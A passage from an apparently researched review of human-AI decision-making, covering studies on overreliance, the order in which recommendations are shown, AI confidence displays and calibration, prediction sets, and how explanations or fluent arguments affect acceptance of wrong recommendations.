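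In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, 95% adopted the model's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants weren't told the correct answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Participants had felt least sure of their own answers to these questions, which partly explains why so many switched.

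A third experiment, with 420 students, made switching harder to justify. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always gave a wrong answer. Half the students discussed the question with the model, and the other half saw only a message presenting the wrong answer as correct, which is close to a plain recommendation. The table shows how many students abandoned their correct answer.

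| | Feedback on earlier questions | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Message only, AI always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Message only, AI always wrong before | 6% | 16% |
| Discussion, AI always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Discussion, AI always wrong before | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to ignore an AI that had always been wrong, but they also became more vulnerable to the first mistake of an AI that had always been right. The students' trust was reasonable, since four correct answers in a row are a reason to believe the fifth. The difficulty in working with an accurate AI is recognising which recommendation is wrong, and a track record doesn't help with this because it only indicates how far to trust the AI in general.

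The plain messages gave students little else to judge the AI's answers by. On the first four questions, students without feedback switched to the AI's answer 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. In discussions they switched 81% and 48% of the time, so hearing the model's arguments helped them tell right answers from wrong ones on these questions, about which they felt confident.

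People mostly started out trusting the AI and lost trust when they saw it fail. In the first experiment, people sided with the model that was always wrong in 56% of disagreements on the first question and 35% on the fourth. This decline did not occur without feedback. A fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, always with feedback. On the last question, people adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

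Users rarely get this kind of feedback in practice, as the rejected mammogram alerts showed. Without it, they can judge the AI only by whether it agrees with them and by their own impressions. Designers who can give users outcome feedback on old cases with known answers therefore have good reason to do so, and to include some cases the AI got wrong.

### When the recommendation comes first

Designers can show the AI's recommendation along with the case or hold it back until the person has answered. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these the AI-first and human-first workflows. In the studies it reviews, people felt more confident and decided faster when the recommendation came first, but they also relied on it too much.

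The usual explanation is anchoring, which means that people who start from a given value tend to adjust it too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested whether time pressure makes this worse. Participants made 36 predictions about students from data on them, with an AI prediction already on the screen and 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. They disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. To induce anchoring, the researchers had told participants that the AI was highly accurate, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect of time than of how common anchoring is.

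*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect of time pressure in pathology, and an average weight on advice of 0.51. That weight isn't in itself evidence of bias, because people should move halfway toward the AI's estimate if it is as good as their own and the errors are independent. Relying more on the AI under time pressure is more suspicious, because having less time doesn't make the AI more accurate. But it does make the person's own estimate less reliable, so some extra reliance may be reasonable.

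Order can matter even when an AI gives no recommendation. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries of product reviews either before or after the reviews. The summaries had the most influence when they came first and were negative. When they came after the reviews, they often changed nobody's opinion.

### When the person answers first

A person's own early answer can also become an anchor. Someone who has already reached a conclusion may have grown attached to it, and has to reconsider it to use the AI's advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that people regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when reversing leads to better results.

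Fogliato and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing the AI's advice, using 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's assessment of each finding immediately, along with its confidence. The other group marked all the findings on an X-ray before revealing the AI's assessments, and could then revise their answers.

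The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they saw that the AI disagreed, they rarely changed their answer and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also rated the AI as less useful. Those who saw the AI's assessments from the start felt that the AI made them faster, but the two groups took about the same time.

The group that agreed with the AI more did only marginally better, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because its members also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. They showed little sign of anchoring on findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because they checked those more carefully.

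With 19 radiologists divided between two groups, a few unusually stubborn or trusting ones could have influenced the result considerably. The researchers also picked X-rays on which experts disagreed, and they counted as correct whatever at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had said. Some apparent errors by the AI or the radiologists may therefore have been defensible readings.

Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019) found that asking for a prediction first improved accuracy slightly, while an earlier experiment by Fogliato's own group found no anchoring and no difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who answered first accepted fewer wrong recommendations. None of these results suggests that answering first makes people much better at telling right recommendations from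 wrong ones. The veterinary study suggests that it makes them less willing to change their answers at all.

### Choosing between the two orders

If asking first mainly reduces switching, its value depends on who is usually right in a disagreement. In the earlier example with 200 questions, only the AI was right on 40 and only the person on 20. Suppose that people who see the recommendation immediately end up with the AI's answer on 60% of the questions where only the AI was right and 40% of those where only the person was right, and that asking first lowers both rates by 20 percentage points. Asking first then reduces accuracy from 78% to 76%, because people miss eight corrections and avoid only four mistakes. If only the person was right on 40 questions and only the AI on 20, the same rates mean that asking first raises accuracy from 78% to 80%.

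The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do:

*Benefit of asking first* = (wrong switches avoided × harm of each) − (right switches lost × harm of each)

If rejecting a correct alert does ten times as much harm as accepting a false one, asking people to answer before they see the recommendation reduces harm only if it prevents more than ten changes to a wrong answer for every change to a right answer it prevents. Judged only by the harm from these errors, showing the recommendation immediately suits an AI that is clearly better than its users at a task where ignoring it is dangerous. Asking first suits users who know more than the AI, or decisions where acting on a wrong recommendation is the more harmful error. It is also safer when nobody yet knows how accurate the AI is in that workplace, because it records what people would have decided alone, which shows whether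 they or the AI tend to be right.

Asking the person first also makes their agreement with the AI informative. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. When they reach the same answer separately, it is right 90% of the time. If the person has copied the AI, their agreement adds nothing and the answer is right 80% of the time. An organisation that uses a person as a second check loses some of that check whenever the recommendation influences the person's first look. The German mammography software avoids this for its alerts by showing them only after the radiologist's own reading.

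Answering first entrenches people in their answers, and the veterinary radiologists were reluctant to ask a colleague, which suggests that people will not always correct this themselves. The software could instead send disputed cases to someone who has not yet taken a position, as in the procedure Berger and colleagues tested. This takes a second person's time, but only on those cases.

A designer can also vary the order from case to case. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes an interface for predicting people's incomes that estimates how likely the user and the AI each are to be right on each case. When the user is more likely to be right, they answer before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise they see the recommendation first. The aim is for users to anchor on the recommendation only when the AI is more likely to be right. This requires a good estimate of the user's accuracy on each kind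 of case, which is hard to get in workplaces where correct answers arrive late or never.

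## Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence display gives users the AI's chance of being right, but leaves them to estimate their own.

### Where the number comes from

Classifiers are programs that sort cases into categories. Most of them compute a score for every possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The software recommends the answer with the highest probability and displays that probability as its confidence. On a yes-or-no question, this confidence is therefore between 50% and 100%.

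Raw probabilities are often too high. Developers correct them using held-out data, which are cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit the held-out cases. On a yes-or-no question, dividing the scores by 2 turns 97% into 85% and leaves 50% unchanged.

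Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used two methods. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D as its next word. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Both methods need access to the model's internal probabilities, which some companies do not provide. The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence.

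### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a program attaches one of three confidence levels to each of 200 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The program is well calibrated when it displays 60% and overconfident when it displays 80% or 95%. Researchers usually summarise such a table by the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to levels with more answers:

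*Expected calibration error* = sum over levels of (answers at that level ÷ all answers) × |share right − stated confidence|

Here the measure is (50 × 0 + 100 × 10 + 50 × 15) ÷ 200, or 8.75 percentage points. It doesn't account for the direction of each gap, so a designer also has to check whether the program is overconfident or underconfident.

Good calibration is not enough to make a confidence display useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the number which answers are wrong. Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly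 chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC for the table above is only about 0.59, counting ties as half.

For language models answering factual questions, Yona and colleagues found published AUC values, which measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding the least certain answers would also mean withholding 52% of the right answers.

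Recalibration brings an AI's average confidence closer to its accuracy but does little to help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, had to pick it out and place it. The model's raw probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. Recalibrating them with temperature scaling lowered the average to 53% and the calibration error from 44 points to 16. The AUC, which measures how well the probabilities separate right placements from wrong ones, stayed about the same (0.64 before and 0.62 after). Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one gave similar results, with a calibration error of 15 points and an AUC of 0.65.

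### Reading the number in a disagreement

A confidence of 80% does not mean that the AI has an 80% chance of being right when it contradicts someone, because the person's own answer is also evidence. Suppose the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability q, on a yes-or-no question where their errors are independent. They disagree only if exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the AI is right is p(1 − q), and the probability that only the person is right is (1 − p)q. In a disagreement, therefore,

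*Probability that the AI is right* = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose a decision has two options, and the AI and the person make errors independently. If the AI is 80% likely to be right and the person 70%, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%. If the AI is only 60% likely to be right, that chance is 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or about 39%. Switching to the AI's answer raises the chance of a correct decision only when the AI is more likely to be right than the person.

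| | Person 60% sure | Person 70% sure | Person 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displays 60% | 50% | 39% | 14% |
| AI displays 80% | 73% | 63% | 31% |
| AI displays 95% | 93% | 89% | 68% |

These figures assume that both the AI and the person are well calibrated. If they are not, the error can be large. Suppose an AI displays 97% on answers that are right only 53% of the time, as the raw probabilities in the puzzle task would have done. Someone who is 70% sure of the opposite answer and believes the display will think the AI has a 93% chance of being right, when the real chance is 33%.

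The rule of switching to the AI's answer when its accuracy (p) exceeds the person's (q) holds even if their errors are correlated. Questions that both get right add equally to p and q, so p minus q is the share of questions that only the AI gets right minus the share that only the person gets right. The same reasoning applies to questions with more than two possible answers, although the AI and the person may then disagree and both be wrong.

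Correlated errors do change how often the AI is right when it disagrees with a person, and how much accuracy can be gained by resolving those disagreements correctly. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate and the person is 70% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of questions and they disagree on 38%. The AI is right in 63% of those disagreements, and someone who resolved all of them correctly would score 94%. If the AI and the person tend to get the same questions wrong, both might be wrong on 15%. They would then disagree on only 20% of questions, the AI would be right in 75% of those disagreements, and someone who resolved all of them correctly would score 85%.

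People take their own confidence into account. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when the AI disagreed with participants, each additional point of confidence they had reported before seeing its answer reduced their odds of adopting that answer by about 42%. They still used the AI too little. After seeing its predictions, they were right 49.8% of the time, although they knew it had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

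### Reliance follows the number, but accuracy may not

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a confidence display leads to better decisions. They had 72 online workers predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants made 40 predictions. Each time, they answered first and then chose between their answer and the AI's. Half saw the AI's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers checked that the model was well calibrated and drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

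Participants who were not shown the AI's confidence switched about equally often in every confidence band. Those who were shown it switched considerably more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same among participants who decided whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its answer. But the display did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final decisions.

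The likely reason is that people and the AI struggled with the same cases. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than they were in every confidence band. The average participant would therefore have done best to switch to the AI's answer in every disagreement, even when the display showed that it was right only 5 or 6 times out of 10. High confidence was a good reason to switch, but people seldom disagreed with the AI when it was very confident.

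Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's confidence would be more useful to people who know something the AI does not. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the AI in half of the groups and telling those participants so. This made no significant difference to how often participants switched, but it lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so they gained little advantage. With only nine people in each of its eight versions, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

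A number can also change what people believe without changing what they do. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, measured how people respond to a model's confidence in each prediction, its stated overall accuracy and the accuracy they observe. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each outcome confidence and stated accuracy accounted for before participants had seen how the model performed.

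| | Belief that the prediction is right | Agreement with the model | Switching to its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the prediction | 11.1% | 0.3% (could be chance) | 0.5% (could be chance) |
| Stated overall accuracy | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Stated confidence strongly affected whether participants thought a prediction was right, but had little effect on whether they followed it. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary, observed accuracy influenced acceptance of predictions more than stated confidence did. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) says the same study found that confidence had a minimal effect on trust, which matches how participants behaved but not what they believed. Participants in the income experiment may have acted on the confidence figure more readily because they had seen it alongside the correct answers in 20 practice cases.

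Telling people that an AI has low confidence or accuracy does not reliably reduce their trust in it. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals. Participants accepted wrong recommendations even on tasks that they mostly performed correctly, and even when told that the system was not confident. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted an AI more when told that it was right 50% of the time than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than chance on a question with two answers. Expressing the 50% as a frequency almost eliminated this effect, so wording such as "5 times out of 10" is an easy improvement on a percentage alone.

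### AI confidence can shift people's confidence in themselves

The rule for disagreements requires people to judge their own chance of being right independently of the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a confidence display can interfere with that judgment. In the study, 270 people each made three blocks of 40 income predictions. They worked alone in the first and third blocks. In the second, they worked with an AI that was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%.

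In the second block, people's confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence, even though they reported it before seeing the AI's answer to each question. It remained closer in the third block, when the AI was no longer used. Among participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, the shift was smaller, and by the third block it was no longer statistically significant.

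Most participants' confidence moved further from their accuracy, which averaged only 64% without the AI's help. In the second block, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any move towards its confidence made them more overconfident. More confident participants were slightly more accurate in the first block (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy in the later blocks.

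In the groups where the AI acted as an adviser, participants with poorer calibration rejected more correct recommendations and made less accurate final decisions. People who are bad at a task tend to be poorly calibrated anyway, so this does not show that the AI's confidence caused their mistakes. Every group also saw the AI's confidence at some point, which left no group for comparison. Some of the shift could be due to practice, or to unusually high or low ratings moving back towards the average. But the effect of feedback suggests that showing users how often they themselves are right is a sensible precaution.

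### What readers infer from a language model's wording

Language models often give answers without stating how confident they are, so readers have to judge reliability from the text. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. The models' ordinary explanations evidently conveyed little of the information in their internal probabilities.

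In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' estimates rose with the confidence expressed, as intended. But readers also trusted longer explanations more, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

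To estimate what would happen if software chose the phrase according to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one, and few participants knew the subjects. They agreed with the AI in 82% of their responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

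### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges on 210 people, who read recorded conversations from the puzzle task and said whether they would accept the AI's latest move. Most could not see the board, so they had to rely on the AI's message.

| The AI's message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
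| With the description, and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and a hedge when the model's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The d-primes corresponding to these averages are roughly 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.25. Well-placed hedges helped a lot, but the researchers could place them well only because they knew which moves were wrong. A real product would have to use the model's own uncertainty, as in the last row, and those hedges left people worse at spotting errors than the description alone. On the moves in this study, the model's estimates had an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, so its hedges could only make people more doubtful in general. A designer should therefore measure how well the model's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones on realistic cases before adding hedges. The plain description needed no uncertainty estimate,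 and it helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

### Sets of possible answers

The software can show a prediction set, a short list that is likely to include the right answer, instead of one answer with a percentage. To build one, developers record the probability the model gave the correct answer in each case held out from training. They then find the threshold that 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 20% and the model gives flu 60%, a cold 30% and dengue 10%, the doctor sees "flu or cold". About 90% of these lists will contain the correct diagnosis if new patients resemble the held-out ones.

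A longer list signals more uncertainty, and a doctor whose own diagnosis is missing from it has a reason to reconsider. The doctor also has to choose from the list, which leaves more room for their own knowledge than a single recommendation does. The method offers little on yes-or-no questions, because a list of both answers shows only that the AI is unsure. The 90% is an average, so lists for an unusual kind of patient may be wrong much more often. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) cites work by De Toni and colleagues on using prediction sets to achieve complementary performance. It also cites Straitouri and colleagues, who report that narrowing people's choices improves their decisions in tasks with several steps.

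### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated confidence number can mislead a rational person making a yes-or-no decision. The paper assumes that if a rational doctor would treat a patient given the AI's confidence and their own, they would also treat if either were higher. This contrived example shows how that reasoning can go wrong. Each cell gives the number of patients, out of 100, who would benefit from a treatment.

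| | Doctor doubts the benefit | Doctor expects a benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a 40% chance of benefit | 60 | 20 | 40% |
| AI gives a 70% chance of benefit | 45 | 95 | 70% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and patients whom the doctor expects to benefit do so slightly more often than the others. The best policy is to treat only the patients in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which gives the right decision for 290 of the 400. But treating the top-left group would mean treating patients because both the AI and the doctor were pessimistic, which no sensible doctor would do. A doctor who follows the natural rule does best by treating only the bottom-right group, which gives 270 right decisions. Such patterns can arise when the doctor knows something about the patients that the AI does not.

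Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence human-aligned if the outcome never becomes less likely when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both increase. They measure departures from alignment by the maximum alignment error, which is the largest drop in the outcome's true probability from one pair of confidence levels to another pair in which neither level is lower. In the example, the error is 40 percentage points, the drop from 60% to 20% in the top row.

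Developers can fix this by recalibrating the display separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The display would then show 60%, 20%, 45% and 95% in the four cells, and the doctor could simply follow it. This requires software that asks for the person's answer and confidence first, and enough past cases at each level of confidence.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants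 saw.

When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. The researchers then used data from 302 other players to recalibrate the AI for the worst-aligned group's version of the game. This cut the maximum alignment error from 20 points to 12, but increased the share of best final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was strong only where the first guess had already been the best one. Alignment therefore seems to matter, but this recalibration achieved only a small part of the potential benefit.

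### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

A designer can also have the AI give reasons for its uncertainty, for example that two sources contradict each other. *Show me the evidence* (also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*) tested this in an experiment with 208 people. Each person judged eight claims. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false with a certainty percentage, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw only the verdict and percentage, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty.

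| | Percentage only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance, and the explanations had no detectable effect on participants' confidence in their decisions or on their trust in the AI. All participants could open the documents behind each verdict, which may have made up for a missing explanation. Participants who saw only the percentage opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw reasons for the uncertainty.

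The percentages could not have helped participants find the errors, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. Participants nevertheless used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Some of the percentages were also hard to interpret, such as a verdict of "false" with 31% certainty. If 31% were the probability that the verdict was right, "true" would have been the better answer. But the researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probability was spread across the possible verdicts. Designers should not present such a measure as the chance that the AI is right.

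## Explanations and agreement with wrong recommendations

By 2020, researchers had published several experiments in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these results and found that in every one, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person working with it.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and its explanations |
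|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When an AI is this much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more recommendations will raise their accuracy, even if it gives no clue as to which recommendations are wrong. If a display makes people more likely to end up with the AI's answer, by the same amount whether only the AI or only the person is right, then

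*Change in accuracy* = increase in acceptance × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

With the fake reviews, a display that raised acceptance by 10 percentage points would add 3.6 points to accuracy through persuasion alone. It would add nothing if the AI and the person were equally accurate. A gain in accuracy is therefore good evidence that explanations help people recognise errors only when the AI is about as accurate as its users. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists seven studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but people with explanations did not outperform the AI in any of them.

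### An AI no more accurate than its users

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI scored about the same, and recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and the other with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI was right about 84% of them. In the third task, they answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 65% of these, and people in a pilot study on 67%.

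About 100 people completed each version of each task. They saw the recommendation straight away and learned the correct answer after every question. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's recommendation in one of these forms:

- **Confidence only:** the recommendation with a percentage.
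- **One answer explained:** the same, with highlighting on the words that most supported the recommended answer, or, for the LSAT, a sentence or two arguing for it.
- **Two answers explained:** the same, with the support for the runner-up as well.
- **Adaptive:** one answer explained when the AI was confident, and two when it was not.

LIME selected the words to highlight, except in an extra version of the adaptive display, where one of the researchers selected them by hand. People wrote all the LSAT explanations, partly because no software at the time could write good ones.

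On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendations with its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%. On all three tasks, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, and no form of explanation was significantly better than confidence only. The beer results are precise enough to make an added benefit from explanations of more than about one percentage point unlikely.

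On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects offset each other in the overall scores. Of the 50 beer recommendations, 42 were right and 8 were wrong, so each percentage point gained on the right ones offsets a loss of about five points on the wrong ones. Overreliance can therefore grow a good deal before it is visible in the overall score.

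The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone judged these reviews correctly. Participants may have seen the AI fail on easy cases and started ignoring its advice. In their comments, 30% of those judging books said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. But everyone doing a task saw the same seven or eight wrong recommendations, so a few unusual reviews could also explain the exception.

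The adaptive display explained two answers for the 25 reviews on which the AI was least confident, which included seven of its eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Eighteen of the 25 recommendations were right, so people still had to work out which ones to reject. The AI made its eighth mistake with high confidence, and the display explained only the AI's answer. Highlights chosen by hand did not raise accuracy either, but among participants judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these highlights rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

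Nobody answered before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how many people with a wrong final answer had switched to it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) also found offsetting effects. People who also saw a predicted outcome followed 83.8% of right recommendations, slightly more than the experiment's average, but rejected only 29.1% of wrong ones. Accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three versions of the task. These differences were small, and the results were preliminary.

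### How an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation is evidence for a recommendation only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Most methods start from the AI's answer and pick out whatever supported it, so they produce reasons for wrong answers about as easily as for right ones. If explanations look convincing for 90% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones, and the AI has an even chance of being right in a disagreement, a convincing explanation should raise that chance only to 53%, while an unconvincing one should lower it to 33%. The useful information is mostly in the few unconvincing explanations, and someone who treats a convincing one as a strong reason to switch to the AI's answer will switch too often.

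Highlighting also affects what people read. Bansal and colleagues show a book review that opens with praise and ends negatively. If the display highlights only the opening, a reader can stop there and miss the ending. Some participants seem to have read this way. The researchers classified comments from roughly 330 people who had seen explanations: 138 said they had used them, 29 mentioned using them to read faster, and only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Reading faster is a benefit, but people who read mainly the highlighted words will mostly see evidence for the AI's answer.

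People may also take the mere display of a system's workings as a sign that it is competent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants could see what the AI concluded from each source separately. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions matched. Participants followed the recommendation more often when they could see that the conclusions matched. It was reasonable to trust a match more, since nobody had told them that it did not make the AI more accurate here. By the same reasoning, they should have trusted the AI less when they saw a mismatch, but seeing one did not change their decisions.

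### Trust and responsibility

Another experiment on car prices examined how seeing an explanation might lead people to accept a wrong answer. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input data to produce errors, so it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw a feature-attribution explanation. Nobody received outcome feedback. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the results.

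Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent switched less often from a right answer to a wrong one (coefficient −0.26). But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more of these switches. Responsibility may matter because people check less carefully when they feel the AI is partly responsible for the outcome. The indirect associations through trust and responsibility totaled +0.43, so the net association between perceived transparency and switching to a wrong answer was +0.17.

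The evidence for the protective effect is weak. The researchers randomised only the explanations and measured everything else by questionnaire after the task, so people who had switched often may have rated the AI highly to justify doing so. Ratings of transparency and trust were also too closely correlated (0.77) to separate their effects reliably. Before any statistical adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. The correlation between seeing explanations and harmful switching was only about 0.1, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The experiment provides better evidence that trust and a sense of shared responsibility are associated with overreliance than that transparency protects against it.

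### Fluent prose

Highlighting leaves people to decide what the highlighted words mean. A rationale gives them the argument, and a language model can write one for almost any answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how far such arguments shift opinions about common sense, where everyone has some expertise. They used 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs. Like this one, the arguments raised possibilities but contained no new evidence.

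People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). These are the averages for the 50 questions about social situations.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

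Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes listeners wonder why it needs an argument. Every version brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. On the other 50 questions, about general knowledge, the difference fell from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46. The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, which may account for some of the change. Participants also only rated answers, so the experiment shows that written arguments can change beliefs, but not how often they would make people switch answers.

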